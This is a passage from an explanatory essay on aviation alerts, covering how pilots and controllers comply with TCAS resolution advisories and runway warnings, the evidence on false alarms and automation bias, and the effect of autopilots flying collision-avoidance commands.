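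The American crew began to roll but stopped after eight seconds because of an error message. They checked their systems, decided the message was false and started again 23 seconds later. By then the controller had turned his attention to the small aircraft. He normally tilted a flight's paper strip after clearing it for take-off, but he told investigators that American's strip was not tilted.

The Delta pilots saw the other airliner and abandoned their landing. The two aircraft, carrying 318 people, came within 670 feet of each other. The tower alarm sounded after the Delta crew had acted, and it confused the controller because the small aircraft he had been watching was getting out of the way. Neither crew received a collision warning in the cockpit. The red lights that might have stopped the American flight had gone out after the small aircraft landed, and they came back on only when Delta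 was on final approach.

Stopping for the message was reasonable, since an aircraft that has been rolling for eight seconds can usually stop safely. The harm came from the delay, which made the controller's clearance dangerous even though it had been safe when given. A manufacturer that tested the warning on a single aircraft would not find this problem, because it depended on traffic on another runway. The NTSB has not yet determined how much the warning and the controller's lapse each contributed.

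### What would a binding runway command need?

A binding runway alert needs reliable tracking of everything that could be on the runway. ASDE-X could have given an alert at LaGuardia if its designers had accepted less certain tracks, but then vehicles waiting harmlessly beside a runway would trigger more false alarms. If each alarm obliged a crew to abandon a landing, busy airports would soon have aircraft climbing into other traffic. Transponders on vehicles would avoid this trade-off, because better position data reduces both missed conflicts and false alarms.

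The command also has to be safe whatever the speed and position of the person receiving it, and "stop" often isn't. Suppose a fire truck drives onto a runway 150 feet wide at 20 miles an hour, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 0.3 g. The truck travels about 74 feet before it stops. If the command comes three seconds before the truck reaches the runway, the truck stops 14 feet short of the edge. If the command comes just as the front wheels cross the edge, the truck stops almost exactly on the centreline, in the path of a landing aircraft. Driving on would take it clear of the far side in about six seconds, which is better if the aircraft is more than six seconds away but may not help if it is closer.

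For aircraft, too, the safest response depends on when the alert comes. Early in the take-off run a crew can stop, but later there is too little runway left and they have to continue. A landing crew can usually climb away before touchdown, but afterwards braking may be the better choice. In Boston the American crew saw that Delta was climbing away and continued their take-off. A rule requiring them to stop could have left them in or near the intersection. A binding system would therefore have to predict where both vehicles could go and choose compatible manoeuvres for them, as TCAS does with climbs and descents.

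Finally, the command has to go straight to the person who must carry it out. Radio relay failed near Washington, where a pressed microphone key blocked the instruction, and at LaGuardia, where the truck's crew did not at first know that the call was for them. Runway status lights do not rely on radio. Their command is also simple, because a driver who has not yet entered the runway can safely stop at the line. The lights provide no further instruction once the driver is past it.

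Terrain warnings show that an alert close to the ground can be binding when the right response is always the same. Most airliners carry a system that compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground and sounds "pull up" if the aircraft is about to hit it. Because the ground does not move, the system doesn't have to choose a direction or coordinate with another aircraft. Speed affects how hard the aircraft can climb, but climbing remains the right response. A false warning usually leads to an abandoned approach, which crews practise regularly. The response is standard enough that some fighter aircraft carry it out automatically. Climbing can still fail if the warning comes too late, because an airliner may be unable to climb as steeply as the slope ahead.

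## How often do people disobey binding alerts, and why?

Estimates of how often pilots fail to follow a resolution advisory (RA) range from 1% to 62%, largely because researchers count different things. The lowest figures come from keyword searches of databases. The highest include pilots who obeyed, but more slowly or gently than the command required. Regulators need to know how common each kind of failure is, because pilots who refuse a command may need a clearer rule, while those who respond too slowly or gently may need more practice.

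### Measuring responses by radar

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. An aircraft's transponder reports each resolution advisory (RA) to the ground, so they could compare the command with what the aircraft did next. In more than nine million flight hours, they found 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not score 144 of these because the transponder messages did not include the vertical speed limits.

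They scored the rest in two ways. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the command requires. It uses the criteria in IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot with TCAS Advisories Using FDM* (2022), which airlines can apply to their own flight data. The lenient method checks only whether the pilot has changed vertical speed as much as the pilot model behind TCAS allows, with a margin of 300 feet a minute for radar error.

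| Response | Strict, 8 seconds | Strict, 12 seconds | Lenient, 8 seconds | Lenient, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | Not separate | Not separate | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The two methods differ most on opposite responses. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS tells the crew to level off. The pilot reacts after five seconds and then reduces the climb by about 480 feet a minute every second, exactly as in the model. Eight seconds after the command, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute, but it will be level less than two seconds later. The lenient method counts this as following the command, while the strict method can count it as an opposite response. Of the 348 responses that the strict method classed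 as opposite, 315 were to level-off commands.

*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international associations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), warned that crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the TCAS instruction in 34% of cases. That figure comes from the strict method of classifying responses, while the lenient method gives 1%. Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may overcount opposite responses, but they would need recordings from the aircraft to confirm this. SKYbrary's article *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, last revised in March 2025, still relies on their study and reports both sets of results.

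### Slow, weak and absent responses

Even on the lenient method, 45% of crews did not respond as the model assumes. Crews followed commands to level off much more often than commands to climb or descend. After eight seconds, 69% were following commands to level off from a descent and 62% commands to level off from a climb. Compliance with commands to climb or descend was never higher than 34% at 8, 12 or 16 seconds on either method.

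Checking the same crews four seconds later helps to separate slow responses from weak ones. Of 177 crews who were responding weakly to a level-off command at eight seconds, 78 were following it properly at 12. Some may have been waiting to level off at the altitude the controller had assigned, which Michalski and Drozdowski describe as a common view of what pilots do. Climb and descend commands were still in force at 12 seconds for 66 crews who had responded weakly at eight seconds and 41 who had not responded at all. Most of these crews were not just a few seconds late. Only six of the 66 were now following the command. Of the 41, 36 still had not responded, four had moved the wrong way and one had begun a weak response.

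Compliance also depended on what the aircraft was doing before the command. The next table combines the study's results for climb and descend commands, using the lenient method at eight seconds.

| Aircraft's movement before the command | Number | Followed | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the commanded direction | 151 | 38% | 32% | 20% |
| Level | 38 | 5% | 29% | 63% |
| In the other direction | 81 | 31% | 54% | 11% |

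Only two of the 38 crews in level flight followed a command to climb or descend, and 24 made no change that the radar could detect. Their aircraft had no climb or descent to reverse, so momentum can't explain the lack of response. The sample is small, and the radar recordings do not show whether these crews could see the other aircraft, missed the command or chose not to follow it.

Pilots often responded incorrectly even at high altitude, where they might be expected to disobey less because they are generally less likely to see other aircraft. By the strict method, only four of 28 responses to climb commands above about 29,000 feet were correct, and 20 were too weak. The type of operation mattered more than altitude. By the lenient method, airline crews followed 59% of commands and business jet crews 40%.

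Crews sometimes maneuvered more than TCAS required. TCAS changed its first command in 169 cases, usually to a weaker one. By the strict method, 46% of crews then told to level off were still climbing or descending too fast eight seconds later, perhaps because they were reluctant to give up the extra room. Only five of the changed commands were reversals. Crews followed two of them, but five cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

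Some crews could not have obeyed a command because their equipment would not have given one. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, TCAS was not operating on 1.4% and was set to give only traffic advisories on another 0.6%. Michalski and Drozdowski attribute the traffic-advisory-only setting mostly to crews selecting the wrong mode.

### Did disobedience bring aircraft closer together?

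Michalski and Drozdowski also examined encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. Vertical separation averaged 625 feet when crews followed a climb command and 297 feet when they did not respond, with one of the latter encounters at only 24 feet. These averages suggest that obeying helped, but the first comes from two encounters and the second from 17.

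Level-off commands show no such pattern. Under the strict method, crews classed as responding opposite to a command to stop climbing averaged 872 feet of separation, compared with 615 feet for crews who followed it. Many of the first group were probably climbing quickly towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet from the other aircraft and levelled off there as planned, so their separation is weak evidence of whether ignoring the command was safe. FlightGlobal quotes EUROCONTROL as acknowledging that the study was "not well placed" to determine whether disobedience reduced safety.

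The radar study also does not report how often people comply with true alerts, which is the figure that matters most in the earlier comparison of a mandate with discretion. Its 55% compliance rate covers all alerts, including those where the aircraft would have passed safely anyway. That rate would be much less worrying if crews mostly ignored unnecessary commands than if they ignored necessary ones. The study does not show whether the mandate improved compliance either, because it has no comparison group of pilots who were free to choose.

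### What pilots report about themselves

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) estimated from a survey that pilots do not follow about 11% of RAs. Of the 3,800 pilots who responded, 1,321 had received an RA in the previous five years and said how many, for a total of at least 2,048. Of these pilots, 194 had received an RA that they could not follow or did not follow precisely, and 139 of them said how many. EUROCONTROL assumed that the other 55 had a similar number each, which brought the total to 229, or 11% of 2,048.

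This figure is much lower than the 45% from radar, perhaps because pilots did not want to admit to breaking a rule, even in an anonymous survey. But the two sources are fairly close on the clearest cases. Of the surveyed pilots who described an RA they had not followed, 46% made no manoeuvre and 6% went the opposite way. Applying these percentages to the overall estimate gives about 6% of all RAs, compared with 10% on the lenient radar method.

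The gap is much wider for weak responses, at about 4% of RAs in the survey and 31% on radar. Many pilots who climb too gently probably believe they have obeyed. The gentle climb near Adelaide would count as a weak response in the radar study, but the captain may well have thought he was following the command. The Boston data described earlier show the same pattern. A stricter rule would do little for pilots who already think they are complying. They are more likely to benefit from seeing their own flight data, and EUROCONTROL recommends that airlines give crews this kind of feedback.

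### Which refusals are justified?

The survey also asked pilots why they had not followed an RA, and 131 gave a reason.

| Reason | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Saw or was avoiding the other aircraft | 59 |
| Command ended before they could respond | 20 |
| Close to the ground | 14 |
| Did not trust TCAS | 6 |
| Parallel or closely spaced runways | 6 |
| Contrary instruction from a controller | 5 |
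| Heard or saw the other pilot resolving the conflict | 4 |
| Other | 17 |

EUROCONTROL considers that about 38% of these cases might be legitimate. In 18 of them, the pilot's reason fits the rule's safety exception, because the aircraft was near the ground or at the limit of its performance, or the pilot had another alert to deal with. In another 20, the command ended too soon, and the pilot did not refuse anything. The remaining 12 are more doubtful. Six happened near closely spaced runways, and in the other six the pilot did not trust TCAS, which justifies a refusal only if the alert was false. Without these 12, the share is 29%.

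The largest group is harder to judge because American guidance sometimes lets pilots disregard an RA when they have the other aircraft in sight, but international rules do not. These visual refusals were most common at low altitude, with 32 below 3,000 feet and only six above 20,000. Blajev and Drozdowski report in *TCAS RA not followed* that 46% of all the RAs that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14% of those they followed.

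Pilots who can see another aircraft may still misjudge what it will do next. EUROCONTROL describes a business jet whose crew was descending to land when they received a TCAS command to climb. They could see a small Cessna ahead and kept descending, not realising that it was descending too. After 13 seconds, TCAS reversed its command, and the two aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. The Cessna's pilot did not see the jet until the last moment. If the jet's crew had obeyed the first command, the aircraft would have had more than 250 feet of vertical separation.

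One crew's refusal can also force a crew that obeyed to change direction. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* describes an encounter between two Boeing 757s in November 2011. The Finnair crew kept the other aircraft in sight and continued descending despite a command to climb. The Thomas Cook crew had correctly followed their command to descend, so both aircraft were descending and TCAS then commanded the Thomas Cook crew to climb instead.

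Even experienced pilots can disobey a binding alert. In June 2011, two management pilots on a Hahn Air business jet over Switzerland followed a controller's clearance to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. They passed an Airbus with a separation of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Investigators could not explain why the pilots followed the controller instead of TCAS.

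Pilots in the survey rarely gave mistakes as the reason for disobeying an alert. Three cited a late or incorrect response by the pilot flying, one a distraction and another incorrect control inputs. But people can only report mistakes they know about, so the survey probably undercounts them.

### What changes pilots' responses?

Some pilots disobey because the command seems dangerous. One crew in the EUROCONTROL study ignored a command to descend because another aircraft was climbing below them, and they thought descending towards it would increase the risk. TCAS can predict that two such aircraft will pass safely after crossing altitudes, but the pilot may see only that the command would take them towards the other aircraft.

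Pritchett and Hansman studied this problem in simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Pilots agreed with the alerts more often when their displays showed traffic in a way that matched the alerting logic. This supports their preference for showing pilots the criteria behind a command.

A display has this effect only if it shows the right information. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that changes to the traffic display made no significant difference to compliance, whereas a training programme was effective. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time that a command was active, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. For a 30-second command, 96.6% leaves about one second of non-compliance, so a brief lapse is enough to stop a run from counting as full compliance.

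Pritchett and Fleming also tested an automatic response, which removed the pilot's delay. It increased full compliance but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance for crossing climbs, in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude.

EUROCONTROL's survey offers weaker evidence that training improves compliance. Among pilots who described a resolution advisory (RA) they had followed, 46% said their simulator instructors warned them beforehand when an exercise would include one. Among those who described an RA they had not followed, the figure was 58%. Unannounced exercises may prepare pilots better for a real alert, but airlines that use them may also train their pilots better in other ways.

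### Does the "cry wolf" effect explain disobedience?

The *cry wolf effect* is a loss of compliance caused by false alarms. After several alarms with no danger, a person responds to the next one more slowly or not at all, even if it is true. Because most alerts about a rare danger are false, the effect could undermine any binding alert that a person must carry out.

Laboratory experiments show that alarm reliability affects how often people respond. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, so those who expected half to be true responded to about half. Most of the others responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

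Matching the response rate to the reliability of the alarms is a poor strategy if people have no way to tell which ones are true. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 75% of them. The response is correct when the alarm is true and the person acts, or when it is false and the person does not:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

Responding to every alarm would be correct 75% of the time and would prevent every loss that a response could prevent, whereas matching would let a quarter of those losses happen. A duty to obey every alarm could therefore help these people, if responding to false alarms did little harm.

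False alarms can also affect how people behave when no alert sounds. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students do a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that missed dangers seemed to reduce only their reliance on its silence. An aid that gave false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and it hurt overall performance more. The simpler account above, in which false alarms affect compliance and misses affect reliance, is therefore only partly right.

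Frequent false alerts may not lead professionals to ignore true ones when they have other information to go on. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied 495 conflict alerts at American air traffic control centres, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often started to resolve the conflict before the alert sounded. They could follow the traffic on their screens, so they did not have to judge an alert only by how often earlier ones had been false.

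Pilots have less information than controllers, but also fewer chances to learn from false alarms. EUROCONTROL cites a European short-haul airline whose crews received one RA every 6,500 flight hours. A pilot there who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years, which is too rarely to learn much about how reliable the commands are. Pilots who fly into busy American airports may receive RAs much more often, and Olszta and Olson found that most RAs there probably came from normal procedures. Pilots may also learn to doubt TCAS from its more frequent traffic advisories or from what colleagues tell them.

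Only six of the 131 pilots who gave EUROCONTROL a reason for disobeying a TCAS command said that they did not trust the system. Open distrust therefore seems uncommon, but the survey may understate the cry wolf effect. A pilot who has received several unnecessary commands may be quicker to look outside and decide that the next one is unnecessary too. That pilot would probably have told EUROCONTROL that the reason was seeing the other aircraft.

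## How often do people obey alerts that are wrong?

People often obey false alerts that they are free to ignore, even when accurate instruments nearby contradict them. How often they do so affects the earlier comparison of a mandate with discretion. If people would follow most false alerts anyway, a duty to obey adds few needless responses, so there is less reason to leave them a choice.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of airliners with computerised "glass" cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire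 afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

The pilots therefore knew what they should do but did something else. A regulator can't find out how crews will treat a false warning just by asking them.

### What an aid adds and takes away

The engine-fire test had no comparison group without the alert display, so it could not show whether automation made pilots less watchful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. They had 10 seconds to respond to the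 gauge before it returned to normal.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and said how to respond. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
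| Omission errors on the 6 unannounced events | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Commission errors on the 6 wrong directives | 3.9 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students followed 65% of the wrong directives. All but one student followed at least one, and 23% of students followed all six.

The students still did better overall with the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. But that comparison counts every mistake equally. If errors from trusting the aid were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as other mistakes, the students would have been better off without it.

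On average, the students estimated that 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, while those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task made more.

The 65% figure comes from undergraduates doing a button-pressing task, so it is not an estimate for airline crews. However, pilots with years of experience did no better in the engine-fire test.

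### Did they see the other evidence?

A person may follow a wrong alert because they never looked at the contrary evidence, or because they saw it and decided to trust the machine. A designer can help people who didn't look by making the evidence easier to see, but those who chose to trust the machine had already seen it.

Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that much of the problem is due to attention. On this account, which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), people who have an aid turn their attention to other things and stop checking its output against the underlying data. Omission and commission errors then have the same cause.

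Manzey and colleagues cite experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants acted on it in one experiment and 75% in another. These participants had generally not checked the readings that would have exposed the mistake. Only a minority of those who had checked all the necessary readings acted on the wrong diagnosis.

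Skitka tested the same question with 70 students, who imagined flying an airliner that had just shaken with a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which stated how often the computer and the gauges were right.

On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the students averaged 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students chose it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. On a similar story about a car, 69 other students averaged −0.01.

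This suggests that people do not generally trust a computer over a gauge once they have both in mind. But the students were answering a questionnaire, with no aircraft to fly and nothing else competing for their attention. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people noticed contradictory readings but discounted them. Others looked at the readings without taking them in. Putting the evidence next to the alert should therefore prevent some of these errors, but not all.

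### Why better aids can produce more bias

Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments found that people failed to catch an aid's mistakes significantly more often when the aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied (reported in Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). This is what we would expect if people stop checking an aid because it is usually right.

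People can take fewer wrong actions with a more reliable aid even if they follow a larger share of its mistakes. If an aid is wrong in 1% of cases and people follow 80% of its mistakes, they take eight wrong actions in 1,000 cases. If another aid is wrong in 10% of cases and people follow 40% of its mistakes, they take 40. The rate at which people obey false alerts is therefore useful only alongside the number of false alerts they receive.

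The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues also showed that a failure affects people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice does. One failure may therefore make someone check more carefully next time. This is little help with collision alerts, because a pilot may receive only one in nine years, and the first wrong one could be fatal.

### From naming the problem to naming the action

Several experiments have tested what people do when an automated aid is wrong, comparing aids that only report a problem, like a traffic advisory, with aids that also recommend a response, like a resolution advisory.

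Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tailplane. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when they were correct. When an aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid because they followed it even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in military command decisions.

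Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared two aids that diagnosed faults and recommended actions. The second also carried out the actions unless the person vetoed them. People with the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when the automation failed completely. But that aid also gave them a fixed period for the veto, so they may have checked more simply because they had time.

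Manzey and colleagues then compared all three kinds of help with manual control, using 56 engineering students and the simulated life-support system. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, by amounts that depended on how much of the work they did. The students had trouble returning to manual control only after using the aid that carried out repairs itself. Automation bias appeared with every aid and did not depend on how much of the work it did. But the groups averaged only 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

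The evidence on the loss of manual skill is stronger than the evidence on obedience to wrong advice. A designer who replaces an advisory alert with a command cannot assume that people will notice more of its mistakes, and some evidence suggests they will notice fewer.

### Does time pressure make people more obedient?

Time pressure might lead people to obey more false alerts, because they have less opportunity to check them, but experiments disagree on whether it increases dependence on automation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found more dependence under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found less, and suggest that the effect depends on the task. One possible reason is that hurried people do whatever is quickest. They follow the machine if checking it is slow, but they may not consult it if they can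 judge the situation at a glance.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the help of an AI system's estimates. The experts judged half of the images under a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong AI estimate. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

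Time pressure made the final estimates after such reversals less accurate, but it did not make the reversals more frequent. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong would have hidden this effect.

The experts could also move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. Researchers often measure this movement as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

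Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. It is 0.5 for a pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 across experiments on advice in general, and 0.54 for general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. In their own statistical model, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

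Rosbach and colleagues' 7% covers only reversals of judgements that had been correct, while the 65% in Skitka's experiment covers every wrong directive that students followed. The two figures therefore can't be used to compare directly how well pathologists and students resist wrong advice.

### Which remedies work, and how fast?

Experience and training seem to help. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think military training and teaching about AI may explain this, but acknowledge that comparing two existing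 groups cannot prove it.

Skitka tested training directly with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the same flight tasks.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| Students must check every directive | 3.31 |
| Students learned about both kinds of error and must check every directive | 2.59 |

Only the last kind of training made a statistically significant difference. It cut commission errors by about a third but did not reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference, nor did adding a second crew member who was also responsible for monitoring. A company that relies on an instruction to double-check, or on a colleague to notice mistakes, may therefore have much less protection than it thinks.

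Training may work better if people experience a failure as well as hear about one. In the life-support experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail were less likely to check its diagnoses.

Holding people accountable has a less certain effect. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports experiments in which students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable, it had no significant effect. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case a threat of blame would not make others more careful.

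In Skitka's engine scenario, students who knew the reliability of both sources usually chose the better one, which gives some support for telling people how uncertain an alert is. But the students had time to compare two percentages, and a pilot may not have that time.

Another proposal is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues used this order for every participant, so their experiment could measure changes of mind but not whether the order reduced errors. Deciding first doesn't always prevent errors, because some people abandon a correct decision when the advice is wrong.

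Most of these remedies are too slow for a collision alert. A person in the life-support simulation had to open between two and four hidden readings to confirm a diagnosis. If each took two seconds, checking would take four to eight seconds, but TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot will start to respond after five. A pilot who had to decide first would take longer, since the FAA allows nine seconds to recognise a collision course and choose a direction.

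When a person has only seconds to respond to an alert, the remedies that can help are those put in place beforehand. These include training and a display that shows the most important evidence beside the alert. Designers can also have the system issue a command only when the data are good enough, and an advisory alert when they are doubtful.

A pilot who gets an engine-fire warning at cruising altitude usually has more time. In that case, a checklist that requires a second sign of fire before the crew shuts down the engine could prevent a serious mistake with little downside.

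### Whose mistake is it under a mandate?

All of these remedies apply only where people ought to check the alert, so they don't fit a duty to obey it at once. If TCAS did give the crew near Darwin a wrong command to descend, the captain was required to follow it without waiting to check, so it would make no sense to accuse him of automation bias for doing so.

Kahn and colleagues, writing about military software, regard overreliance as human error unless the operating procedures tell people to follow the recommendations uncritically. In that case, the people who designed the command and those who made it mandatory are responsible for the mistake. They decided to replace the person's judgement with the machine's, so they have to show that the machine's judgement is good enough.

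A designer may have evidence that people catch some of an advisory alert's mistakes, but should test a mandatory command on the assumption that people will follow it every time it is wrong. A company that requires immediate obedience can't also count people's judgement as a safeguard against false alarms.

If a rule had made the students in Skitka's first experiment follow every directive perfectly, they would have responded correctly to all 88 events that the aid handled properly, about five more than they did. They would also have followed all six wrong directives, about two more than they did. The rule would have been worthwhile unless a wrong action was more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a missed one. This threshold overstates the rule's benefit, because some of the five missed responses were probably lapses that no rule would have prevented.

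Under a mandate, the way to reduce harm from wrong commands is to issue fewer of them or to choose commands that do little damage when wrong. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would undo the benefit of the mandate.

### Can people still catch a gross failure?

A mandate can go too far if it leaves people unable to recognise an obviously absurd command, since no designer can foresee every fault.

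Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes the skill involved as noticing when the information in a cockpit does not fit together. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had selected a mode in which the same setting meant 3,300 feet a minute. At an approach speed of 150 knots, that angle requires only about 880 feet a minute, so the aircraft was descending almost four times as fast as they intended. The crew did not notice the contradiction before the aircraft hit a mountain.

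People need this skill, but Mosier argues that it depends more on analysis than on intuition, so it takes time. A pilot with five seconds to respond cannot work through the displays to see whether they agree. An exception to a mandatory command should therefore cover only contradictions that crews can recognise immediately, such as a command to descend when the ground is clearly just below.

The wording of the exception matters because an exception that lets crews reject wrong commands also lets them reject right ones. Suppose 10,000 commands include 1,000 that are needed to prevent a collision and 10 that would cause one. If crews may refuse any command that seems wrong, they might reject five of the dangerous commands and ten of the necessary ones, which would prevent five collisions and allow ten. Under a narrower exception, they might reject only three of the dangerous commands and one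 of the necessary ones, which would prevent three collisions and allow one.

Crews could practise the narrower exception in a simulator, using commands that contradict something obvious. But people learn more from an aid's failures than from its successes, so a pilot who has practised refusing false commands may also hesitate over correct ones. An airline that introduces these exercises should measure how quickly its crews obey correct commands before and after.

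## What is gained when the machine acts on its own alert?

A pilot who hears "climb, climb" may climb late, too gently or not at all. An autopilot that carries out the command avoids most of these failures, but it also carries out wrong commands before anyone can question them. The benefit of automatic action depends on how often people respond badly to alerts and how much harm the machine does when it acts without cause. Airliners, fighter jets, trains and cars have all partly moved from warnings to automatic action, and the balance is different in each.

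### Autopilots that fly the resolution advisory

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function that links TCAS to the autopilot. A traffic advisory arms the function. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet a minute inside the range that TCAS allows, so a command to climb at 1,500 feet a minute produces a climb at 1,700. Once the conflict is over, the aircraft returns towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet a minute. The crew can fly the manoeuvre by hand, following guidance bars on the display, or go back to the ordinary procedure at any time.

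Crews seem to accept the function. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. That is much higher than the 55% of crews who followed their RAs in the lenient radar analysis, though it isn't quite a compliance rate, because crews who disconnected the autopilot may still have followed the RA by hand. In 2021 the function was active on only slightly more than 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft, although Airbus was fitting it to all new aircraft and some older ones only needed it switched on.

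*VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, reports 2011 simulations that extended the idea to all aircraft with TCAS. In the baseline, 30% of pilots below about 5,000 feet and 10% above it ignored their RAs, and the rest responded exactly as TCAS assumes. The baseline risk ratio was 0.323, so TCAS removed about two thirds of the collision risk. This is worse than the ratios given earlier for pairs of equipped aircraft, partly because some of the simulated aircraft had no TCAS.

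The next table shows the risk ratio when every aircraft with TCAS also has the autopilot function and manoeuvres at 0.25 g.

| Delay before the autopilot responds | If pilots who ignored RAs still do | If the autopilot flies every RA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.303 | 0.116 |
| 4 seconds | 0.309 | 0.125 |
| 5 seconds | 0.330 | 0.155 |
| 7 seconds | 0.386 | 0.229 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from flying commands that pilots would have ignored. With a delay of 4 seconds, flying the same RAs more precisely reduces the ratio only from 0.323 to 0.309, while flying all of them reduces it to 0.125. The last column is a best case because it assumes no crew disconnects the autopilot.

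A delay of 5 seconds matches the standard pilot's response to a first command, but the middle column shows a slightly higher risk than the baseline. The simulated autopilot also took 5 seconds to respond to a changed command, while the standard pilot takes 2.5 seconds. SESAR therefore recommended a delay of 4 seconds or less. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* states that the manoeuvre starts within 3 to 5 seconds, so the slowest permitted response is slower than SESAR recommended.

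The autopilot also flies unnecessary RAs. In the simulations, its extra 200 feet a minute took aircraft slightly further from their assigned altitudes than a perfect pilot would have. But it produced fewer deviations of more than 550 feet than realistic pilots did, because it did not overreact.

### Using the faster response to wait longer

A faster response also lets the alert come later. At cruising altitude, a resolution advisory (RA) comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach, so a pilot who takes 5 seconds to respond has about 30 seconds left for the manoeuvre. An autopilot that responds in 2 seconds would have the same time if the RA came 32 seconds before the closest approach.

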